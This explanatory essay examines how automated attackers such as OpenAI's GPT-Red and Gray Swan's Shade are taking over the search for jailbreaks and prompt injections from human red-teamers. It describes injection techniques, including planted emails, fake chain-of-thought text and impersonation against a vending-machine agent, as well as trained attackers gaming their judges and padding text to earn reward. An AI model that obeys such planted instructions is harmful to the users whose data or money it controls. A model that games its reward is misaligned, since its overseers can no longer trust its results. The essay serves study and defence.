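# How the work of human red-teamers changes as automated attackers take over the search for attacks

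## What human red-teamers do and how their work began to be automated

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures before somebody else does. AI red-teaming descends from security red-teaming, in which teams break into an organisation's computers at its request. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of security red-teaming, though they acknowledge that others think AI is too different from ordinary software for that to work.

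With an AI model, the failure is usually something the model writes or does, such as instructions for a weapon or a payment nobody asked for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming broadly enough to cover unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse as well as security flaws. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI red teams often search for inputs that cause the bad behaviour. Most people picture this search when they hear "red-teaming", and developers have increasingly handed it to AI models since 2025. Human red-teamers, who used to do most of the searching, also do a good deal of other work.

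Two kinds of attack are very common. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to break its rules, for instance by answering a question it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone else plants an instruction in something the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it and drop its task. NIST attributes the weakness to the way these systems combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted source. It also counts injections that the user types in directly, and calls the planted kind "indirect". The danger is greater when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, run code or spend money.

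The usual score is the attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define it as the share of inputs that produce a failed response. They warn that a second run may give a different figure, and that using it to compare unlike applications can mislead. The choice of denominator causes at least as much trouble, because the rate can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. A scenario is a test setup that fixes the target's task, what the attacker controls and what counts as a failure. If an attacker tries a hundred inputs in each of ten scenarios and exactly one succeeds in each, the rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. The same problem arises in the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where people made 271,588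 attempts on 13 models and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. But contestants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, and 12.8% of these succeeded.

Developers also use successful attacks for adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas web browser after finding a new class of prompt injection through its own automated red-teaming. Adversarial training requires many attacks, whereas one good example can be enough to report a flaw.

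### An exercise in six stages

A red-teaming exercise has six stages: choosing the threat, building the scenario, searching for attacks, judging the results, triage and diagnosis, and reporting and checking the fix. In practice, teams often return to earlier stages. The published literature documents the search for attacks much better than the stages before and after it. In a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming that Sinha and colleagues draw on, every paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the scoping work that comes before an engagement or the analysis of vulnerabilities. Teams may well do this work without writing it up.

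A company might have an email assistant that reads the inbox, summarises it and sends replies. The assistant must never send a customer's file to a stranger.

Someone first has to choose this failure to test, out of everything that could go wrong with the assistant. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest tying each area of testing to a question about what the risk is, whom it affects, and who or what poses it. Here the risk is a leaked file, which would harm the customer, and it comes from an outsider who can only send the company an email. OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first choice, because they know the early test results and the model's likely capabilities, and outside experts then broaden or refine it.

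The next step is to define the scenario. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, each scenario specified an innocent task for the user, the place where the injection goes, the harmful action and the criteria for success. For the email assistant, the user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes one message from an attacker who controls only the text of that message. The assistant fails if it sends the file to an outside address. These choices partly determine the result. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants see the conversation beforehand and told them the exact action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less, so they treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest built around a simulated email assistant, varied the difficulty in another way. At the easiest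 level, the attacker's email was always one of the two that the assistant read. At the harder levels, it first had to appear among ten search results.

The red-teamer then searches for an attack that works by writing an email, running the scenario, checking the result, changing the email and trying again. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which steps towards a successful attack each submission had completed, and 839 of them made 461,640 submissions. Each try takes little effort and the feedback is quick, so this is the obvious stage to give to an automated attacker, a program or AI model that generates attacks and adjusts them to the target's responses.

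In the email case, software can check whether the file was sent out, but judging whether the user would have noticed is harder. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the action and a language model to score the assistant's final reply from 0 to 10 on, among other things, how well it hid what had happened. The reply had to score above 7 for the attack to count. They based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. When there is no action to check, people disagree a lot. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers re-rate a sample of attempts to make a chatbot say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Sometimes nobody has defined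 the failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares the search in such cases to looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles", and makes working out what counts as harmful a separate step before the search for attacks.

If the search has produced four hundred emails that work, triage means finding out how many different problems they represent and which of them matter. Software can remove exact copies (the submissions to *LLMail-Inject* shrank to 208,095 distinct prompts), but two emails with no sentence in common may exploit the same weakness, which text matching alone won't show. Diagnosis asks why the attack worked. The model may have obeyed the stranger, a filter may have missed the message, or perhaps the assistant should never have been able to send attachments to unknown addresses. The records that Abdelnabi and colleagues published help to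 separate such cases. About 29,000 distinct prompts got the model to take the forbidden action, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences.

Finally, the team reports its findings, and somebody checks the repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a finding usually includes the input and output, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. The company might then retrain the model, or require a person to approve any attachment to a new address. Replaying the old emails would be a weak check, because attackers adapt. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* ran a stronger one after the first phase, when they strengthened their defences, blocked the earlier attacks and paraphrases of them, and invited people to attack again. Somebody also has to confirm that the assistant still sends the files it should, because an assistant that refused to send anything would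 pass a test for leaks. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the chatbots that were hardest to attack tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

### Who does the work, and for what pay

Ahmad and colleagues find in-house staff, who are salaried, useful early in a campaign for setting a baseline and getting a sense of where to look, and when legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away.

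Outside experts have knowledge that the developer lacks, for example of medicine, law or the politics of a region, and are somewhat independent of the developer. They may be individuals, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols.

Contestants work for prizes, and most of them win little or nothing. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had 464 participants and a prize pool of $40,000. An equal split would have given each participant about $86, or roughly fifteen cents an attempt, but contest prizes are not split equally. In the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), first place paid $8,000 and seventh place $250. Each challenge also carried a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. Gray Swan, which hosted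 the $40,000 contest, ran five more rounds of it up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Its partners include the UK AI Security Institute and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report, with large prizes for prompt injections against agents in real use.

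Contract and crowd workers get paid by the task or by the hour. Ganguli and colleagues paid 307 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and paid 17 people on the freelancing site Upwork $20 an hour. Paying by the task rewards volume, and some workers responded by writing one template and repeatedly changing the words in it, with little thought for whether the attacks were useful.

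### From crowdworkers to language models, 2019 to 2022

Early red-teaming relied on crowdworkers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but that Facebook AI Research's offensive-message detector would classify as safe. The detector was a safeguard for chatbots and online forums. The researchers retrained it on a thousand messages that had fooled it and had the workers try again, for three rounds in all.

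It was adversarial training with people as the attackers, and it partly worked. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. On test messages from all three rounds, the final detector scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 41.8 for a detector trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. But its score on the Wikipedia comments that had served as the original training data fell from 83.3 to 78.0. Its resistance also did not fully carry over to a new kind of attack. When the researchers let workers place their message inside a conversation, where an innocent phrase can become offensive, the workers' average rose to 2.89.

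Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied attacks on chatbots themselves, on a much larger scale. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four kinds of safety treatment. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of "harmful". Among models trained on human ratings of their answers, the larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds of models showed no such trend.

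The gaps in that dataset matter more than its size for the later argument about what people contribute. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write it. A few Anthropic researchers who knew the system tested the models informally and found a class of attack, based on role-play, that was missing from the crowd's thousands of attempts in the released data. The researchers also called fully manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow, and planned to compare it with automated methods.

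Earlier in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, had already described a method for using one language model to attack another. The attacking model wrote questions, the target (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered them, and a trained classifier flagged the offensive answers. With a one-sentence instruction and no examples, the attacker produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each success. The most aggressive version succeeded with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. A version with a stronger penalty for straying from its starting point wrote questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid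 human attackers.

This moved two of the six stages, the search and the judging, to machines. People still chose offensive language as the threat and wrote the instruction, and the judge was a classifier trained on conversations in which crowdworkers attacked chatbots. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing. Their results suggest that the two found different failures, since 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine's. They also warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of harm, however many questions the attacker asked.

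By July 2026, OpenAI had made an automated attacker part of its model development. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker's prompt injections were used to train GPT‑5.6 and that human red-teaming will continue alongside it.

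## How an automated attacker is trained and where people enter the process

GPT-Red and its targets learned through self-play, in which a developer trains an attacker and a defender against each other so that each improves. Both are language models that learn by reinforcement learning, which means that a model tries something, gets a numerical reward, and becomes slightly more likely to do whatever earned a high one. The attacker that DeepMind trained in 2022 practised instead on a chatbot that stayed the same throughout.

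### One round of self-play

OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red describes a procedure in which each round of training starts with a scenario. In the example of the email assistant that must never send a customer's file to a stranger, the software draws a task for the defender, such as summarising the morning's mail, and picks one defender from a pool. It then selects where the attack will go, perhaps the body of one email, and gives the attacker the goal of making the assistant send the file to an outside address.

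Each scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red could change a single tool response (the text an agent gets back when it opens an email or runs a search) or a few unprivileged files. It could not change privileged files, such as the one holding the user's standing instructions for the agent. It could usually see the user's latest message and the original text where it would insert its attack.

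The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft. Only the final version counts towards the reward. Often the attacker also sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which can show how close a failed attempt came to working. It can also write short programs that try many variants at once. OpenAI tested this method with an attacker that had no special training, and successive revisions succeeded in more scenarios than the same number of independent attempts.

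Before the final attack goes in, automatic checks using ordinary code or language models test whether it is valid. They might require the attack to fit the format of an email, for example, or to stay under a certain length. An invalid attack gets no reward. Otherwise, training could reward the attacker for changing things that no real outsider could reach.

The defender then resumes its task from the point where it reads the email, and a judge examines the result. The attacker gets a reward if the file went to the outside address, and the defender gets one if it resisted the attack and finished the summary. The software uses these rewards to update both models, then starts another round.

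In the last step, after self-play had ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write prompt injections and mixed them into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, the model it was about to release. GPT-Red stays inside the company, where outside attackers can't use it.

In simplified form, the attacker and the defender play this game:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_\alpha(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_\delta(s,a)}\;\big(v(s,a)\,f(s,y)\big)$$

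Here *s* is a scenario. *A* is the attacker, α stands for all its adjustable numbers, and *a* is the attack it writes. *D* is the defender, δ stands for its adjustable numbers, and *y* is everything it does after reading the attack. *v* is 1 if the attack obeys the threat model and 0 otherwise, and *f* is 1 if the attacker's goal was met and 0 otherwise. The 𝔼s are averages over scenarios, attacks and responses, so the expression is the share of attempts that are both valid and successful. Training adjusts α to raise that share (the "max") and δ to lower it (the "min").

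The formula omits the defender's other job, which is to complete the user's task. Under the formula alone, a defender that ignored all email would score zero, the best possible score, so OpenAI also rewards the defender for completing the task. The attacker gets no reward for only disrupting that task, so the actual game is not quite zero-sum.

The formula also assumes the best possible attacker, but training yields only the best one found so far. A defender that beats this attacker may still lose to an attack that the attacker never found.

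### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A developer could skip training an attacker and instead train the defender on a list of attacks collected from human red-teamers, other models or real incidents. The "max" then disappears from the formula, and the defender only has to lower its average failure rate on those attacks. It might do so by learning to ignore instructions in emails generally or by learning to recognise the phrasings on the list, and the reward is the same either way.

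OpenAI says it trains an attacker because lists of attacks are small, so models overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to anyone who adapts. Facebook's crowdworkers exposed a version of this problem in 2019, when they beat a retrained detector by moving their messages into a conversation.

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker, each of which tried to make a model break its developer's instructions. One attacker worked from written instructions alone, one could also practise on the defender, and one learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests held out from training. The other two attackers could write new attacks indefinitely, but they did not learn from the results.

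During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose when the attacker found another. Simple commands to ignore previous instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks emerged later. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. The experiment used a smaller model as the defender and one family of tasks, and OpenAI has not published an equivalent comparison at GPT-Red's full scale.

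Fixed attacks have the same limitation when used as tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection reports that a single planted message with fixed wording succeeded in 3.1% of episodes on one internal test and 3.6% on another. Reflection adds that these figures do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

### Why attackers repeat one trick

Reinforcement learning can lead an attacker to repeat one method, because reusing what works is the surest way to earn the next reward and a new method earns no more. The most aggressive of DeepMind's attackers in 2022, for example, kept returning to the same word. A thousand such successes may reveal only one weakness, and a defender trained on them learns to resist only one trick.

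Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tackled this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. They first gave the attacker many different goals. A language model wrote some of these from a couple of examples and derived others from an Anthropic dataset of human red-teamers' attempts to get unsafe answers. Each goal came with its own question for the judge, such as whether the reply explained in detail how to embezzle money, so the same output could not satisfy every goal.

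The attackers still fell into a few habits of style. A request for a satirical newspaper column, for instance, could serve many goals. The researchers therefore had the attacker make a series of attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing from its own earlier ones:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(p_t),\,\phi(p_T)\big)$$

The newest attack is *p* with the subscript *T*, and earlier attacks have the subscript *t*. The function φ turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and "sim" measures how alike two lists are. The "max" means that only the most similar earlier attack matters, so an attack that nearly repeats any earlier one gets almost no diversity reward, however much it differs from the rest. In the full version of the method, the researchers also removed the part of each list that reflected the goal, which left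 mostly style and tactics.

They then multiplied the diversity reward by the reward for success, so an attack had to be both new and effective to earn a high reward. They also included a length penalty in the product, because the attacker had learned to raise its diversity reward by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

The table shows the results for jailbreaks. Success is the share of attempts whose output OpenAI's content filter classified as unsafe. A higher diversity score means more varied styles.

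| How Beutel and colleagues produced the attacker | Attack success rate, per attempt | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and one example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Varied goals, each with an example attack to stay close to | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, plus the reward for new styles | 79% | 0.48 |

The method gave up some success for much more variety. The figures also differed a good deal between training runs, and the 79% overstates how often the attackers met their goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies met the specific goal, rather than just tripping the general filter, success fell to 3% for the attackers that made a series of attempts. These attackers had mostly learned to trip the filter and ignore their goals. Prompt injections avoided this problem because the question specific to each goal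 was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of prompt injection attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied pool of defenders to make its attacks less repetitive. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is less effective against a pool of defenders that resist different attacks, because the attacker has to find each one's particular weakness. OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders and then replayed the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. The replayed attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

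### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that the company was already using on the product. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator and get back a complete record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI does not show them that reasoning. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

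OpenAI also saw attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. It retrained the agent, focusing on attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also led to changes outside the model, for example in monitoring.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, was a much bigger project. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. The training scenarios covered web browsing, email and calendars, other software tools, coding and images. OpenAI made most of them by adding an attacker to tasks it already used to train its models. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.3, according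 to OpenAI's announcement, or since GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper.

OpenAI tried the finished attacker, GPT-Red, on a live AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It was given a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and it then used impersonation to achieve all three goals on the real machine. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and said new safeguards were being tested. Attacks developed in a simulation can evidently carry over to a live agent, although an outsider would seldom have such a close copy to practise on.

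In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also broke 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

The effect on GPT-5.6 depends heavily on which attacks one counts. OpenAI's announcement says the model had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections as the company's best production model of four months earlier. GPT-5.6 failed in 0.05% of attempts against GPT-Red's own direct injections in scenarios held out from training. It failed in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-Red's indirect injections in the contest's scenarios, without the additional safeguards that surround the model in a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI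 built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that fewer than 23% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% on the older GPT-5.

All of these rates fell sharply, and OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it was better prepared for this attacker than for any other. The 0.05% rate therefore applies only to attacks by GPT-Red, not to those by a person or a differently trained attacker.

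OpenAI also replayed the human contestants' attacks from 2025, and none worked on GPT-5.6, though the contestants had no chance to adapt them to the new model.

The 0.05% success rate shows why developers want machines for this part of the work. At that rate, 20,000 attempts yield about ten successful attacks. Contestants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe made about 585 attempts each on average. If they succeeded as often as GPT-Red, ten successful attacks would take all the attempts of about 34 contestants, and a thousand would take about 3,400 contestants. Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacks that still work, which people could not realistically provide by hand.

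### Where people enter

People still set up the search. OpenAI's staff decided which tasks to convert, which parts of them an outsider could plausibly control, and which goals to give the attacker, such as stealing data or deleting files. GPT-Red then searched for attacks within those limits. In a footnote to its comparison with the contestants, OpenAI says that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. Models can also do some of the setup. Beutel and colleagues chose the kind of goal and wrote two samples, then asked a language model for 200 more.

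People also have to decide what counts as a valid failure. For jailbreaks, OpenAI scores an answer by how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible. It rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. If either rule were missing, the attacker could be rewarded for prompts that nobody would call a jailbreak.

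First attacks often come from people as well. Beutel and colleagues drew 5,000 training examples from human attempts in the Anthropic dataset. Few of those attempts would have worked on the newer model, but they covered a wide range of harms. For Atlas, OpenAI planned to copy techniques it saw real attackers using and feed them into the training loop. GPT-Red responds well to sample attacks and general advice on strategy, so a red-teamer with one good idea can have it generate variations. OpenAI engages outside experts for automated as well as manual testing, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

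The judges need checking, partly because attackers learn to exploit them. Some of the attackers OpenAI trained found requests where the judge's rules were ambiguous, so that a harmless answer counted as a failure. Jain, in *Securing Agents in the Wild*, warns that simple automated judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks. These false positives matter more as models become harder to break. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one safe response in 200 as a failure. In 20,000 attempts with ten real failures, it would also report about a hundred false ones, and somebody would have to find the ten real failures among them.

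Reflection checked its judge, which decides whether a model refused a request, by having three people label each of 600 responses. The judge agreed with the majority on 91.5% of them and differed on about 51. The people sometimes disagreed with one another too. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.6 out of 1 with six categories, and 0.8 once Reflection merged refusals with answers that steered the user elsewhere. OpenAI's replay of the contestants' attacks at first showed one success, but a person reviewed it and found that the judge in that test was wrong.

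Finally, people cover what the attacker does badly. The Next Web, drawing on interviews OpenAI's researchers gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers keep catching things it misses. According to OpenAI's paper, GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks, which may explain these weaknesses. OpenAI plans to extend the training to all three, so human red-teamers may not keep this part of the work.

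### How contestants' attacks train Shade

Gray Swan, which hosts contests on its Arena platform, also sells an automated attacker called Shade. According to Reflection, which commissioned Shade to test Beam, Gray Swan trained Shade's attacking models on a range of strategies, including techniques from Arena. Shade attempts each scenario up to 200 times. Gray Swan trained its prompt injection model against Anthropic's Claude models, so Shade's results on other developers' models may not be directly comparable.

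Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* says that more than 15,000 people attack models on the Arena and that every Shade scan includes their latest discoveries. It does not explain whether the company retrains Shade on new techniques or adds them to its instructions. Another product page, *Find AI Failures Before They Find You*, makes the stronger claim that every attack pattern Shade runs builds on findings from the Arena. These are sales claims, but Reflection's account supports the basic point that contestants' techniques go into the attacker's training.

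The contestants are therefore helping to train their automated substitute. A contestant may win one prize for a new technique, which Shade can then use on any number of customers' models. NIST, a US government agency whose AI centre helped to analyse data from one of the contests, says that such data can also improve later security evaluations.

If Gray Swan's description is accurate, Shade replaces people in applying known techniques but needs them to find new ones, since the company promises attacks more up to date than anything published. Automated attackers may not always need people to find new techniques. During training, an early version of GPT-Red found the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and according to OpenAI it was new when GPT-Red found it. Outside researchers discovered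 it independently around the same time.

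## What theories of search and automation predict for human testers

Whether automated attackers will keep needing people to supply new techniques depends partly on how often a long search still finds something new. Software testers met this problem earlier with fuzzers, programs that feed software many generated inputs to make it fail. When a fuzzer has run for a week without causing a crash, the tester has to guess whether the software is sound or the fuzzer has stopped trying anything new.

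### The chance that the next attack is of a new kind

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology to answer this. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest won't catch every species, but can estimate how many are missing from the number of species caught only once or twice. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and the program behaviour it causes as the insect's species. In red-teaming, the insects could be successful attacks and the species the weaknesses they exploit.

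The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance *U* that the next find is of a new kind:

$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of finds so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a red team has found 1,000 successful attacks, including five kinds seen only once. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, so the team should expect to find one after about 200 more successes. At the 0.05% success rate that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections had against GPT-5.6, that would take about 400,000 attempts.

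Böhme tried the method on a fuzzer testing an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had been taken by exactly one input, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours the chance was about 8 in ten million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found no crashes, but the owner could now estimate what another day of testing would find.

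For AI models, the estimate depends on how a reviewer sorts the attacks into kinds. It drops to zero if the reviewer treats the five unusual attacks as variants of familiar ones, and rises sharply if the reviewer counts every new wording as a new kind. Ecologists have the same problem. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

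The estimate also covers only attacks that this attacker could produce. Böhme compares the problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. DeepMind's most aggressive attacker of 2022 might have received a very low estimate, because an attacker that keeps reusing one word rarely finds anything just once. A low estimate can therefore mean that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks while the model still has many weaknesses.

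Finally, the method assumes that the attacker searches in roughly the same way throughout, whereas an attacker in self-play changes as it learns. Even a fuzzer that adapts to feedback can make the forecast inaccurate. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it reached 83.3%. Forecasts made later in the run were much closer.

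### The rising cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of adding computing power, using data from two fuzzers and almost three hundred open-source programs. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding each additional bug within the same time limit required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. On one set of programs, 512 machines would cut the time to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute, but would add only a handful of new ones.

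The reason lies in how rare the remaining bugs are. If *p* with the subscript *i* is the chance that a single input reveals bug *i*, the expected number of different bugs found after *n* inputs is

$$S(n)=\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)$$

A bug that one input in 1,000 reveals will probably stay hidden for the first 100 inputs and will almost certainly have appeared by the 10,000th. If one input in 2,000 reveals the next bug, one in 4,000 reveals the one after that, and so on, then each doubling of the number of inputs finds roughly one more bug. Finding ten more bugs therefore takes about a thousand times as many inputs.

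The rule depends on rarity being spread out in roughly that way. It fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the timings of real runs on fewer machines. They also assumed that machines could share discoveries instantly, so actual costs would be higher. They studied ordinary software, and the failures of language models may follow a different pattern.

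If the pattern does carry over, somebody who changes the search space can save a lot of computing. For example, the current attacker might find a certain weakness once in a billion attempts using text, but once in a hundred using images. Switching to images would then be equivalent to about 23 doublings of computing. Anthropic's researchers made this kind of change by using role-play, and Facebook's crowdworkers made it by moving their messages into a conversation.

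But the mathematics doesn't require a person to make the change. Böhme and Falk held the fuzzer fixed, and security researchers who discussed the results with them pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude. GPT-Red, an improved attacker, outlasted an ordinary GPT-5.5, and an early version of it found a new class of attack by itself. The exponential growth in computation is therefore a reason not to run the same attacker for longer, but it is a reason to hire people only if they can improve the search more cheaply than a new attacker could.

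Human testers' advantage should last longest where the automated attacker's owner has set the limits of its search. GPT-Red can't attack through a channel that its scenarios leave out, and it gets no reward for a harm that its judge doesn't recognise, so somebody has to notice these omissions. This advantage may also shrink, since Beutel and colleagues already had a language model write most of their attack goals. People face diminishing returns too. A thousand contestants who have all read the same guides may find little more than a hundred would.

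### Whether attack search is the expert part of the job

A machine can take over most of the search without reducing the number of people employed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks that either people or machines perform. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks can also bring people back into production, an effect they call reinstatement. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

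All three forces could affect red-teaming. Automated attackers displace people from the search, cheaper tests may lead developers to order more of them, and somebody has to build training scenarios and check automated judges. The task model doesn't predict which force will be strongest.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, predict that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easier tasks in an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If automation removes the harder tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment rises.

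Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work was automated by computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work and kept tasks such as counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

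If the attack search is the easy part of the six-stage red-teaming exercise, automating it leaves human red-teamers to choose threats, build scenarios, settle disputed judgments and work out why attacks succeeded. There would be fewer of them, and they would earn more. If the search is the hard part, the remaining work might be mostly labelling outputs, removing duplicates and filling in reports, which more people could do for less money.

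The search for attacks seems to include both low-skill and expert work. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers swapped words in a template, which takes little skill, but finding the role-play attack they missed took people who knew the system. If machines only take over varying known techniques, as Gray Swan's account of Shade suggests, red-teamers who can invent new ones should become more valuable. They would lose that advantage if automated attackers also became good at inventing techniques, because their skill would no longer be scarce.

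The answer will also differ between groups. For a biologist testing whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice, trying different prompts probably takes the least expertise and judging the model's responses takes the most. Contestants and many crowdworkers do little except search. Autor and Thompson assume that each worker in an occupation must perform all of its remaining tasks, which doesn't fit people whose job is almost entirely search. They may lose the work even while salaried red-teamers get a raise.

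### How people learn to check a machine's work

Both economic theories assume that somebody will be able to do the expert work that remains. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave a reason to doubt this. Once a plant is automated, its operators mostly monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes skill and a good understanding of the process, but skills deteriorate without use, and the operators now get little practice. Bainbridge also argued that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and that the operator's contribution may matter more as the system becomes more advanced.

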